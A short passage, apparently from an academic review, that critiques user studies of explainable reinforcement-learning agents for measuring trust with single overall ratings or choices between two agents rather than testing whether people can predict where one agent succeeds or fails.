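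None of the studies that used trust ratings showed participants both good and bad agents. The only two that reported increased trust used agents that people had reason to doubt: the coffee-making agents of Singh and colleagues and the brittle Amidar agent of Druce and colleagues. Participants may have meant something sensible by their ratings, such as that they would trust the Amidar agent whenever the border on the screen was green, but we can't tell this apart from blind trust using a single overall rating.

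Asking people to choose between two agents is a similarly limited test, because the warehouse worker has only one agent and needs to know which orders it handles well and which it handles badly. Frost and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked people whether an agent would succeed from a particular position. Watching the agent in unfamiliar places made no significant difference to their answers.
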